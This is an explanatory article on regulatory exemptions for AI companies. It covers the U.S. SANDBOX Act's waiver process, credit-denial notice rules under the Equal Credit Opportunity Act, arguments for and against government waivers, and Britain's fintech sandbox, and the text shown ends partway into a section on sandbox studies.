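# Exempting AI developers from regulation: the arguments for and against waivers

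## What it means to exempt an AI developer from a rule

A regulatory exemption frees a company from a legal duty that would otherwise apply to it. In the United States and Europe, AI companies, their trade associations and their political allies have sought several kinds of exemption, asking governments to waive existing rules, delay new ones, accept voluntary promises in place of binding law, and limit lawsuits over injuries. Supporters argue that many rules predate the technology, block useful products and help foreign competitors. Opponents argue that exemptions remove accountability from the firms with the riskiest products.

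Much depends on an exemption's legal details, as a request about bank loans shows. In September 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2025) invited companies and the public to propose regulatory reforms that would promote AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, submitted a long list in its *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One item concerned the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, which requires lenders to give specific reasons when they turn down an applicant. The Chamber argued that this requirement keeps lenders from using AI models whose scores are hard to interpret. It asked for an "explainability safe harbor" that would let lenders use such models under their own internal governance while, in the Chamber's account, still meeting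 the Act's transparency requirements. The Chamber did not specify what a rejected applicant would receive.

Consumer and privacy groups answered the same White House request. *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center* rejected the premise that existing laws hinder AI and called those laws a necessary protection for the people AI affects. The National Consumer Law Center's *Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* opposed weakening any rule that protects the civil rights of people seeking loans, housing or work.

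The duty to give reasons binds the lender that uses a model, not the developer that built it. But a developer will struggle to sell a credit model that banks cannot lawfully use, so exempting the lender often helps the developer too.

### Which law the relief touches

If a bank got what the Chamber asked for, the effect would depend heavily on which layer of law had changed, because at least five layers apply to the same rejected loan.

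The top layer is the statute, a law that a legislature passes. Under the U.S. Code (2020), the compilation of federal statutes, a lender's statement satisfies the Act "only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". Only Congress can change that requirement, and an agency can excuse a lender from it only if Congress has given it the power to do so.

A regulation is a binding rule that an agency writes under a statute. Regulation B fills in the details of the credit Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer-finance regulator, can amend it, normally after public notice and comment. The details can help an AI lender. RegReport's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* (2020) covers a post in which the bureau pointed out that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and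 concluded that the framework had "built-in flexibility". A lender therefore has to identify the factors behind a denial, but not explain how its model works. This requires less than the Chamber's complaint suggests, though finding the true factors inside a complex model can be hard.

Guidance is an agency's published view of what the law requires. It isn't binding like a regulation, but firms tend to follow it because the agency that wrote it also enforces the law. The Chamber complained that federal guidance on banks' use of models acts as "de facto regulation". The CFPB issued a circular about the use of complex algorithms in credit denials in 2022. The American Bar Association's *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI* describes another from September 2023, under which lenders using AI could not rely on the bureau's model notice forms if those forms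 failed to capture the specific and accurate reasons for a denial.

CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular among the documents the bureau withdrew on May 12, 2025. The withdrawal gave lenders a weak exemption at most, because the statute still required them to give specific reasons. NCLC (2025) noted that the bureau criticised none of the specific interpretations and described the mass withdrawal as a pause in using the documents for enforcement while it reviewed them.

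A federal agency that waives its own regulation does not change state law. Colorado's SB-205, an AI law that the Chamber attacked in the same letter, covered financial services among other sectors. Relief under one federal statute also does not extend to another. The American Bar Association points to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which has a separate notice duty and its own regulation.

Last, some laws give an injured person a private right of action, meaning that the person can sue without waiting for a government to act. Under the credit Act, a lender that breaks any requirement owes the applicant actual damages, in an individual suit or a class action, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Civil liability*. Applicants have five years to sue, up from two, according to the Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). So a bank with a lenient regulator could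 still face a class action years later.

So "the government waived the rule" is an incomplete description, because other legal duties may remain. According to Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would allow temporary waivers of federal regulations and guidance, but not of statutes, state laws or consumers' rights to sue. Under such a waiver, a bank could be exempt from Regulation B and still have to give a rejected applicant specific reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

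### The forms of relief

Governments have eight main ways of relieving a company of a duty, or of never imposing one. The table shows the usual pattern for each, though individual laws vary.

| Form of relief | Who grants it | Whom it covers | How long it lasts | Which duties remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual waiver: a decision that a named party need not follow a particular rule | The agency responsible for the rule, if the law allows | The applicant | Usually a fixed term, on conditions | Every law and rule that the waiver does not name |
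| Supervised testing, or a regulatory sandbox | The regulator running the programme | The firms it admits | The test period | All rules, except where the programme adds specific relief |
| No-action letter: a statement that a regulator does not intend to take enforcement action | The regulator | The product or practice in the letter | Until it expires or the regulator withdraws it | The rule itself, which other enforcers and private plaintiffs may still invoke |
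| Size threshold | The legislature or agency writing the rule | Every firm on the exempt side of the line | While the rule stands and the firm stays on that side | Laws without the threshold |
| Delayed start date | The legislature or agency behind the rule | Every firm awaiting the new duty | Until the new date | Laws already in force |
| Preemption: federal law displaces state law | Congress, or an agency acting within power from Congress | Every firm subject to the displaced state laws | Indefinitely, or for a set term | Federal law, and state laws outside the displaced field |
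| Safe harbour: protection from penalties or lawsuits on stated conditions | Usually the legislature; sometimes an agency | Anyone who meets the conditions | While the firm meets them | The conditions, and every duty outside the protection |
| Voluntary commitment in place of law | No formal grant: a government accepts a promise and holds off regulating | The companies that sign | As long as they choose to honour it | Existing law; no court or regulator can enforce the promise as law |

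Waivers are an ordinary regulatory tool that long predates AI. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), from ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, uses "waiver" where Congress has expressly let an agency excuse someone from a rule and "exemption" where the power is implicit, but acknowledges that agencies use both words loosely. Agencies often have mundane, sensible reasons for granting waivers. The Regulatory Review's *How Agencies Should Use Waivers and Exemptions* (2018) mentions Hurricane Sandy, after which the federal transit regulator waived several requirements at once, and drones, which needed adaptable rules.

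"Sandbox" is the most ambiguous of the terms. Britain's financial regulator opened the first one in 2016 and gave participants temporary relief from some compliance requirements. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) describes the sandboxes under the European Union's AI Act as leaning more towards advice and testing. Authorities there may temporarily relax duties such as documentation or logging if fundamental rights are not at risk, and the company remains liable throughout. A firm in a sandbox may therefore be exempt from a rule, or it may only be receiving extra supervision.

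A no-action letter protects a firm from only the agency that issued it, and only until that agency changes its position. The CFPB published a policy on such letters in January 2025 and withdrew it four months later, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). These letters can be hard to distinguish from waivers. The law firm Steptoe, in *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI*, describes the SANDBOX Act as in effect a government-wide programme of enforcement discretion.

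Thresholds and delays attract less attention because nobody has to apply for them. Under the credit Act, a lender that acts on no more than 150 applications in a year may give its reasons orally. AI bills often impose duties only on the biggest firms. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes a draft federal bill from June 2026 that focused on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and left most companies that merely use AI outside its direct scope. As an example of a delay, the CFPB in 2025 extended the compliance dates for a rule on small-business lending, the subject of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on IR 1071 Rule* (2025). A delayed rule remains law but protects nobody until firms must comply, and firms that expect a second extension have little reason to prepare.

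The June 2026 draft would also have preempted, or displaced, state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). How much this would relieve developers depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. A demanding federal rule would replace one duty with another, but if there were no federal rule, preemption would be a moratorium, a period in which states may not regulate at all. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

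How generous a safe harbour is depends on its conditions. A lender that qualifies through its own internal governance is close to judging itself. If it must instead show an outside auditor that its stated reasons match what the model did, the safe harbour starts to look like a different rule with the same purpose.

Voluntary commitments leave the most judgement to companies. In September 2026 President Trump and leaders of firms including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the accord, it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Until that happens, a company that drops them breaks its promise without violating a statute.

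### A temporary waiver compared with no rule at all

Congress could let the CFPB excuse one bank for two years from the duty to give specific reasons for denying credit. The bank would have to apply, describe the risks and accept conditions. Every other lender would still have to give reasons, so the bureau could compare complaints and errors at the exempt bank with those elsewhere. After two years the duty would return unless someone decided otherwise.

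If Congress instead repeals the duty, no lender applies for relief or reports anything, and no lenders remain under the rule for comparison. Anyone who wants the protection back has to win a new vote. Repeal, unlike a waiver, moves the burden of proof from the bank seeking relief to the public seeking protection, which will probably have worse evidence.

That is the best argument for temporary waivers, but unlike repeal, they excuse some firms and not others. ACUS warned that this can create bias or the appearance of it. The exempt bank's competitors also keep paying for compliance. ACUS therefore recommends that agencies treat similar applicants alike, announce how long each waiver lasts and explain their decisions in writing. It also advises an agency that has approved many similar waivers to consider revising the regulation, a process that lets the public comment.

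A trial can also turn into deregulation. Kraus calculates that renewals could extend a two-year waiver under the SANDBOX Act to ten years, and under the bill Congress would receive an annual list of rules to amend or repeal. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* presents the bill as a way to experiment "while still preserving accountability", whereas the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls it a mechanism for broad deregulation. A trial that ends in repeal can still be honest if bad results would have stopped it and adapting the rule was a real option. Kraus gives the example of self-driving cars, which arguably need new standards rather than none.

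### Five questions for any exemption

1. What harm does the rule prevent? Notices of credit denial exist partly to make lending decisions transparent, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*. An applicant who learns that a mistaken debt sank the application can dispute it. That harm survives the move to AI, and may grow. A requirement for manual controls in a vehicle that no human will ever drive is a much easier one to give up.

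2. What does compliance cost? The Chamber put no figure on the credit notice when it asked for the safe harbour. Broader evidence exists but is soft: Kraus cites a 2025 survey, commissioned by a trade association, in which 44 percent of US-based developers said regulation had delayed their AI products. Those are firms' own reports, and they cannot show whether the delay was worth it. Still, the cost is real if a better model would have approved people whom the old one rejects.

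3. What replaces the rule? For the Chamber's lenders, the answer was internal governance. Buscemi and colleagues summarise a stricter approach from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, under which regulators running a sandbox should set safeguards and exit criteria in advance, keep collecting data, and ask whether a less intrusive measure would do.

4. Who can end the relief? A regulator can usually revoke a waiver if the company breaks its terms. Preemption without an end date lasts until Congress acts again, however much evidence of harm the states collect. With a voluntary commitment the position flips, because the company can walk away from its side of the bargain.

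5. Who pays if something goes wrong? If the private right of action survives, a lender that wrongly withholds its reasons can owe damages even when no regulator will touch it. If the safe harbour blocks the lawsuit as well, the rejected applicant bears the loss.

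## The SANDBOX Act and waivers of federal rules

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750) on September 10, 2025. The bill would give the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) one year to open a programme through which companies could ask the federal government to waive or modify rules that impede their AI products.

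Any product that uses or contains AI, even in part, qualifies for the programme, as does any business model that relies partly on AI. Companies could seek relief from almost any agency regulation, including one that Congress expressly ordered the agency to write, and from guidance, bulletins and published answers to frequently asked questions. On a day of many AI proposals in Congress, The American Prospect singled out this bill for its "sweeping potential". The definitions alone seem to justify that description, since a bank or a hospital could make an ordinary service eligible by building some AI into it.

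### From application to waiver

An applicant names each rule it wants waived and explains why. It also describes the foreseeable risks, sets out how it would reasonably mitigate them, and argues that the benefits outweigh the risks once those measures are in place.

This weighing of benefits against risks is the bill's main safety test, and it favours the applicant. The benefits that count include gains to consumers, new jobs, progress in AI and the applicant's own operational efficiency. Only three kinds of risk count: risks to health and safety, unfair or deceptive trade practices, and "economic damage", which the U.S. Senate text defines as likely "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". A delivery robot that damages a fence would meet that definition, but a faulty model that leads a lender to refuse someone a mortgage probably wouldn't. Discrimination and loss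 of privacy are not listed, so an agency worried about either would have to fit it under one of the three.

OSTP has 14 days to pass a complete application to every agency responsible for one of the rules. Each agency consults the private sector and technical experts, then has 90 days to decide, with one possible extension of 30 days. OSTP must take public comment on its general criteria for judging applications, but the Act does not require comment on individual applications.

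Refusing a waiver takes an agency more work than approving one. The agency lists the foreseeable risks either way, and if it approves, it also describes the safeguards. If it refuses, it has to explain how the waiver could cause harm, estimate how likely the harm is, and explain why it could not approve part of the request or fix the problem with conditions. An agency that would approve a safer version can recommend changes, and the applicant then has 60 days to revise the request.

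Hendrix and Lennett (2025), in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*, reported that if an agency misses the deadline, the OSTP director is "permitted to presume" that it does not object. Under the bill, however, the presumption is mandatory and only the next step is optional. The director "shall presume" there is no objection and "may proceed with the application". OSTP could therefore still decline to go ahead, so an agency's silence does not mean automatic approval. A waiver also takes effect only after the applicant signs an agreement with both OSTP and the agency head.

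That agreement is a weaker safeguard than it looks. It is meant to bind the applicant to measures against the risks listed in the agency's record of decision, but an agency that missed the deadline has produced no record. The bill does not specify which risks the agreement must then cover. This gap matters because an agency too short of staff to answer in time is probably also too short of staff to monitor the product afterwards.

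If an agency refuses an application, the applicant can appeal to the OSTP director. The director has 60 days to decide whether the appeal "sufficiently addresses" the agency's concerns and, if it does, approves the application despite the agency's refusal. The bill sets no further standard and does not require the director to hear from the agency again. It also uses the general statutory definition of "agency", which does not exclude independent regulators, so OSTP could apparently overrule the Federal Reserve on a banking rule.

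OSTP can also file applications itself whenever its director thinks a waiver would advance AI in the United States. Agencies still review these applications, but Kraus points out that if an agency refuses one, OSTP can appeal and then rule on its own appeal.

The bill lists four kinds of decision that count as final and that courts can therefore review, including an agency's decision on an application and the grant of a renewal. The list does not clearly include the director's ruling on an appeal. A court might well review that ruling anyway, but an opponent may first have to convince the court that it can hear the case.

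### Renewal, and the route to repeal

A waiver lasts two years, and OSTP can renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. Renewal is close to automatic, because the director must grant it unless the company has broken its agreement and failed to fix the breach, or circumstances have changed so much that the company needs to submit a new application. The agency that wrote the rule has no vote, and the company does not have to show that the trial went well.

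Ending a waiver early is even harder. The director may revoke it only if the company breaks its agreement, and must first give the company 30 days to correct the breach. If a product injures people while its maker keeps to the agreement, the bill gives neither OSTP nor the agency express power to stop the trial. Evidence of harm could count as a changed circumstance when the waiver comes up for renewal, but that may be nearly two years away.

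The reporting duties are much better. Companies with waivers must report any harmful incident within 72 hours and file periodic reports on risks, incidents and benefits. OSTP must report to Congress every year, naming each company with a waiver, describing any harm to the public and counting the consumers affected. If OSTP did this conscientiously, the public would learn more about these products than about most others.

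OSTP would also send Congress an annual "special message" listing rules to amend or repeal. The stated reason is that companies have operated safely without them, but the director may add any eligible rule to the repeal list "for any reason". The message must also explain why Congress should amend or repeal the rules that agencies refused to waive. An agency's finding that a waiver would be dangerous could therefore make the rule a candidate for repeal.

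A committee that had not acted on a resolution to adopt the recommendations within ten legislative days would lose control of it, and the House would debate it for only two hours. Kraus says the procedure needs only majority votes, with no filibuster, but the bill's text supports this only in part. It bars debate on the Senate's motion to take up a resolution but, unlike the House provisions, doesn't limit debate on the resolution itself, so a minority might still be able to block one.

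### What happens to liability

Accounts differ on whether a waiver under the bill protects a company from legal liability. Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* describes "temporary liability protections". Hendrix and Lennett write that companies with waivers are not immune from civil or criminal liability, but they quote the watchdog group Public Citizen, which said the bill favoured "corporate immunity".

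Under the SANDBOX Act, while a company keeps to its agreement, no agency may prosecute it, fine it or suspend its licence for breaking a rule named in the waiver. Consumers keep every existing right to sue for actual damages or for an equitable remedy, such as a court order to stop the conduct. The company must also announce publicly that it is not immune from civil liability. The phrase "temporary liability protections" is accurate about fines and prosecutions but misleading about lawsuits, and "corporate immunity" overstates the protection.

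Even if people keep the right to sue, a waiver may make their cases harder to win. Injured people often support their case by showing that the company broke a safety rule, and a company with a waiver can argue that the rule did not apply to it. The bill does not settle whether that defense would succeed.

Cruz's bill leaves companies unsure whether an agency could punish them, after a two-year waiver ends, for what they did under it. Barron and Rakoff (2013), in *In Defense of Big Waiver*, distinguish a true waiver from a decision not to enforce: "waiver immunizes; nonenforcement merely looks the other way". Conduct under a true waiver is lawful, so the agency cannot punish it later. If the agency has only decided not to enforce a rule, it can change its mind until the time limit for bringing a case runs out. Cruz's bill uses the word "waiver", but it bans enforcement only while the waiver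 is in effect.

### A lender asks for relief

In the credit-denial request, a lender wants to use an AI model whose scores it cannot readily explain, so it applies for a waiver of the parts of Regulation B that govern the reasons it gives to rejected applicants.

OSTP takes its full 14 days to forward the application to the CFPB. The bureau uses its 90 days and the 30-day extension, then refuses the application. The lender appeals, and 60 days later OSTP's director overrules the bureau. OSTP then has 45 days to supply the written agreement. The process takes up to 239 days, or about eight months, plus the time the lender spends writing its appeal.

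The bureau would have trouble defending its refusal in the bill's terms. An applicant who is rejected over a mistaken debt and never learns why has lost a loan, but has suffered no physical harm to property. The loss is therefore neither "economic damage" nor a risk to health and safety. The bureau would have to argue that the practice is unfair or deceptive, perhaps because vague reasons mislead people. The lender can count faster processing of applications as a benefit.

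The waiver frees the lender from some of the regulation's details, but the lender must still explain its denials, which is the duty it complained about, because OSTP cannot waive the credit Act itself. The CFPB could still enforce the Act, since the bill blocks enforcement only of the rule that the waiver names. If the lender misreads its waiver and sends vague letters, it risks a class action.

A modification might help this lender more than a waiver. The CFPB could, for example, approve a method for working out which factors weighed most in a complex model's score, and let the lender rely on it. The applicant would still get real reasons, and the lender would know what satisfied the regulator. The bill permits such modifications, but the CFPB can already make them for every lender at once by amending Regulation B.

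A waiver would help a company much more if no statute imposes the same duty as the regulation. The bill's practical effect is therefore hard to predict from its broad definitions, because someone has to check how much of each rule's duty Congress wrote into statute.

### Do old rules fit AI badly?

The Senate Commerce Committee said in its announcement that the bill would help regulations keep pace with rapidly changing technology. Supporters argue that agencies wrote many of their rules before modern AI existed, that some of those rules make little sense for it, and that changing a regulation takes a long time. Goodwin (2025) opposes the bill in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* but also calls federal rulemaking "incredibly slow and rife with uncertainty".

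Regulation also harms people when it delays useful AI. Cruz has pointed to AI diagnostic tools that can help stroke patients recover, and Kraus, who is sceptical of much of Cruz's case, agrees that such delays do harm.

When OSTP asked which federal rules hindered AI, respondents named many. Kraus describes two examples besides the Chamber of Commerce's request about credit denials. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, urged the Federal Reserve to make sure that generative AI falls outside its 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of quantitative models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, pointed to transport rules that assume a human operator and so could slow the arrival of autonomous cars, drones and ships.

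The transport example is the most convincing, because a rule that assumes a human operator may protect nobody when there isn't one. The banking request is weaker. A bank that relies on a model needs to know when the model is wrong, and it needs this at least as much when the model can invent a plausible figure. The methods in the 2011 guidance may suit generative AI poorly, but if so, the banks need better guidance. In the credit case, AI has changed the cost of complying with the rule but not the rule's purpose. The rule's age is no reason to change it, though the cost of compliance might be.

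Kraus makes the related criticism that the bill lets Congress adapt rules as well as scrap them but does nothing to encourage adaptation. He also doubts that the bill would matter as much as either side expects, because the Trump administration has been removing rules without it. Within a month of President Trump ordering a review of his predecessor's AI policies, the Labor Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against job discrimination, took AI guidance off their websites. The administration has also told agencies to plan the removal of ten regulations for every new one.

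Companies say they want predictability as well as fewer rules. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, a collection of supporters' statements, the chip designer Arm argues that a transparent waiver process would reduce the uncertainty that slows innovation. A waiver would reduce uncertainty for the company that holds it, but its competitors and customers would have to keep track of which firms were exempt from which rules, and until when.

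The programme would produce evidence about which rules are unnecessary, but a successful trial is weaker evidence for repeal than it appears. The companies that apply may be unusually careful or well advised. They also operate under safeguards written for their product, with a 72-hour reporting duty and a good deal of attention. If nothing goes wrong, the trial suggests that those safeguards can replace the rule, but repeal would remove both. Congress could instead choose to write the successful conditions into an amended rule, which the fast-track procedure allows.

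### The analogy with the early internet

Cruz also appeals to history. In a 2024 op-ed, he and former senator Phil Gramm credited the Clinton administration's "hands-off approach" to the internet in the 1990s with extraordinary growth. Kraus describes the record they rely on. President Clinton published a framework for electronic commerce that called for the private sector to lead and governments to avoid undue restrictions. He also signed the 1996 law containing Section 230, which shields online platforms from some lawsuits, and a 1998 law that temporarily barred new state taxes on internet access.

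This argument has some merit. American internet companies did come to dominate the world, and a heavy licensing regime in 1996 could easily have favoured the telephone companies of the day. But Kraus notes that policy in the period was less hands-off than Cruz and Gramm suggest. The Justice Department's antitrust case against Microsoft restricted a dominant company's behaviour, and Congress imposed privacy duties on websites that served children.

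Kraus also asks whether the approach was still beneficial once social media arrived. He cites a 2024 survey of American teenagers in which 56 percent of those who used social media said it hurt their sleep and only 5 percent said it helped. The question is fair, but the evidence is weak, because the teenagers were judging their own sleep and nobody knows what rule from the 1990s would have helped them.

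Cruz also blames heavy regulation for Europe's shortage of large technology companies, and he makes a similar argument about competition with China. But Kraus points out that most of the European Union's major technology laws came long after the American giants had become dominant. A 2002 electronic privacy directive may have discouraged investment in online advertising, but it can't explain the whole gap. Kraus thinks Cruz's argument is stronger on fragmentation, since a European company that wants to expand may face 27 national regimes where there is no common EU policy. More recent complaints do fit Cruz's account. In a trade-association survey that Kraus cites, 59 percent of small European technology businesses developing AI said regulation had delayed their products, a larger share than among American developers. The survey reflects recent conditions, however, so it does little to explain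 how American companies became dominant.

Even if Cruz is right about the 1990s, the analogy doesn't support waivers very well. Clinton's policy was mainly to avoid writing new rules for a new medium. Existing laws generally still applied online. A lender that moved its business to a website in 1998, for example, still had to explain its denials under the 1974 credit law. Section 230 is an exception, because it protected platforms from lawsuits they might otherwise have faced. But the early internet is mostly a precedent for holding off on new AI laws. The SANDBOX Act would instead exempt companies that use the new technology from existing laws, which the Clinton administration rarely did.

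### Who gets the waivers?

Another objection is that the bill lets a White House office decide which companies must follow the law, and officials there might favour their friends. This objection would apply even if every rule on the list were outdated.

Richard Epstein, a law professor who favours small government, made the general case against this kind of power in *Government by Waiver* (2011), which was aimed at the Obama administration. He argued that waivers are more insidious than commands because people resist orders, while a company that depends on an official's goodwill for its exemption has every reason to keep quiet. It will hesitate to challenge the government in court, and officials can ask it for favours in return for the exemption.

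Epstein's main example came from the 2010 health-care law, which set new requirements for health insurance that some employers' very basic plans could not meet. By early March 2011 the health department had granted 1,040 one-year waivers, covering more than two million people, to organisations including PepsiCo, Foot Locker and many union branches. Epstein asked what would happen to employers without the money to go through the process or the connections to be heard in Washington.

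It's a good question, but the figures show only that the department granted many waivers, to companies as well as unions. They don't show that it turned anyone away for lack of connections. The waivers also kept people insured. Epstein accepts that some waivers are an ordinary part of government. His remedy is to have fewer rules, so someone who agreed with him could dislike a rule and still prefer repealing it to a programme that excuses one company at a time.

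Goodwin, policy director at the Center for Progressive Reform, raises a current version of the same worry from the political left. He argues that political control of regulation used to favour whole industries but now favours individual firms. The Clean Air Act lets the president temporarily exempt facilities from toxic air pollution standards on certain conditions, and Trump officials invited requests for exemptions by email. Trump also temporarily exempted the drug company Pfizer from a 100 percent tariff on imported drugs, and Pfizer agreed to charge state Medicaid programmes less for some products.

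These cases show that an administration will trade exemptions for things it wants, though they don't establish that OSTP would do so. Cheaper medicine for the poor is a relatively benign demand, but the tariff exemption gave the president leverage over Medicaid prices, which had nothing to do with the tariff. Goodwin fears that the next company might offer a large donation to a presidential library.

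Barron and Rakoff, two Harvard law professors, offer the most careful defence of broad waiver powers. They use the term "big waiver" for an agency's power to set aside major requirements that Congress itself passed, such as the school-testing provisions of the No Child Left Behind Act, and "little waiver" for the power to make occasional exceptions. They argue that Congress finds its detailed laws almost impossible to revise when the parties are deadlocked, and that a waiver power lets an agency keep those laws up to date. They also argue that it makes Congress more willing to pass a detailed law, because any mistakes need not be permanent.

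They admit that legislators can take credit for a strict law that they expect an agency to waive, and can avoid a difficult vote on repeal. But they think the arrangement works if courts and the usual principles of administrative law constrain the agency. They also think critics miss an advantage of waivers, which is that the original law remains as a baseline. Congress can tell an agency to replace a requirement only with something equally effective, which is a much more precise instruction than telling it to do something effective.

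Only part of this defence carries over to the SANDBOX Act. Deadlock in Congress is a good reason to let an agency waive a statute, but Cruz's programme covers only rules that agencies wrote, and an agency can usually amend its own rule without Congress. The deadlock argument therefore applies only to rules that Congress ordered agencies to write. For other rules, the remaining justification is that rulemaking is slow. The bill also makes no use of the baseline. A company has to show that benefits, including its own efficiency, outweigh risks, but not that the public would be as safe as under the rule. Barron and Rakoff mention a much stricter model from farm law, which lets the Secretary of Agriculture waive an inspection requirement for grain exports in an emergency or where this "would not impair the objectives" of the law.

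The other difference is who decides. Goodwin notes that Congress has long let agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Railroad Administration grant waivers. There, the agency head decides, and the public generally has some opportunity to see the request and comment. Under the SANDBOX Act, the agency that knows the rule decides first, but OSTP, which has no responsibility for enforcing the rule, can make the final decision. The near-automatic renewals make this worse, because a waiver granted in one president's final month would largely bind the next president's OSTP.

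Still, the bill requires more openness than Goodwin suggests when he writes of "little transparency, accountability, or oversight". OSTP must publish its criteria and name every recipient to Congress. The written agreement covers the risks in the agency's record, so OSTP has no obvious way to add an unrelated favour, though nothing prevents a private understanding. When OSTP wins a waiver on its own application, it must publish the terms, and any company may apply to use them. This makes OSTP's power to approve its own appeal, which looks the most alarming, the least open to favouritism. Extending this openness to every waiver would answer a good part of the objection. Making the agency's refusal final, or letting OSTP reverse it only on proof that the public would be equally well protected, would answer most of the rest.

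In September 2026, Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the bill's deregulatory mechanism "unprecedented". Whether it is depends on the comparison. Barron and Rakoff cite a law that let the Secretary of Homeland Security waive any statute to build a border fence, which is a much stronger power but covers a much narrower subject. Utah has had a sandbox for all industries since 2021. At the federal level, the bill does seem new in combining control by one White House office, coverage of every industry that uses AI, final authority over the agencies and a fast route to repeal.

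Supporters reply that the bill leaves accountability in place. "A regulatory sandbox is not a free pass," Cruz told a hearing on the day he introduced it. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, he added that judges were already applying consumer protection, negligence and copyright law to AI, and that "conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI." This is true of lawsuits under those laws, but it can't be true of the waived rules, because a waiver lets a company do something with AI that a regulation would otherwise forbid.

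The Commerce Committee also notes that more than fifty countries have set up sandboxes for financial technology. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that supervised experiments are inherently reckless, but it doesn't answer the objection about the White House, because a country can have a sandbox without letting its leader's office overrule the regulator.

### Where the bill stands

The Chamber of Commerce and the Abundance Institute back the SANDBOX Act, and Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, told Cruz at the hearing that he would support its approach. NCLC joined a letter opposing the bill. NCLC's summary refers to waivers of "federal law", which overstates the bill's reach, since federal statutes would stay in force.

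None of this has moved the bill through Congress. AIP's *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act*, a tracking page from the American Institute of Physics, shows no cosponsors and no action since the bill was introduced. Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which has the bill, but it was not among the ten bills on the agenda for the committee's September 16 meeting to consider legislation, *Executive Session 25* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Cruz will have to reintroduce it.

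The idea has since spread to other bills. In March 2026 Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced the PIONEER Act, which, according to the bill-summary site Congress.wiki, would create a similar waiver programme inside OIRA and limit courts to reviewing whether agencies had followed the Act. A version for financial companies has advanced further as part of the larger CLARITY Act, and PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) describes a campaign by civil rights, labour and consumer groups to persuade the Senate to remove it.

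## Waivers for AI in financial services

Finance has more experience with sandboxes than any other industry, so the case for the AI waivers in the CLARITY Act, a bill mostly about cryptocurrency, can draw on more evidence than the case for Cruz's economy-wide programme. Supporters say financial sandboxes bring useful products to market sooner without putting customers at greater risk. Researchers have found decent evidence that sandboxes help the firms that enter them, but they know much less about what happens to those firms' customers.

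### How the British sandbox works

The first sandbox came from a review of financial technology that Britain's finance minister requested in 2014. According to the UK Government's *UK ‘regulatory sandbox’ helps fast-track safe fintech innovation*, one of the review's main ideas was a way to test new services safely before a full launch, and the March 2015 Budget confirmed the plan. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, opened the sandbox in 2016.

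A firm applies to the sandbox with a particular product, and the FCA asks whether the product is new, whether customers stand to benefit, whether the firm needs a sandbox, and whether it is ready to start testing. According to its 2017 review, the FCA received 146 applications in the first two rounds and accepted 50. Each accepted firm agrees a test plan with the FCA that covers the number of customers, the length of the test, the safeguards, and what happens to customers when the test ends.

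The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can help firms test products in several ways, and relief from rules is only one of them. Many start-ups have no licence, so the FCA can give them a restricted one that covers only the test. It can also advise a firm on how the rules apply to its product, waive or modify one of its own rules, or promise in writing not to take enforcement action over the test. It can't waive an Act of Parliament. Before it waives or modifies one of its own rules, it must find that the rule is unduly burdensome or fails to serve its purpose in the firm's case, and that relief would not undermine the FCA's objectives, which include consumer protection.

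Firms in the British sandbox often had to provide safeguards that their competitors outside it did not. Firms that used digital currencies to move customers' money had to promise a full refund if the money was lost in transit. Where software gave financial advice, qualified human advisers checked its output.

### What the studies measured

Dozens of countries had copied Britain's regulatory sandbox before anyone properly tested it. *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*, a VoxEU article by the economists who did the first evaluation, noted that there was little evidence on whether sandboxes helped firms raise money, and none on how they might do so.

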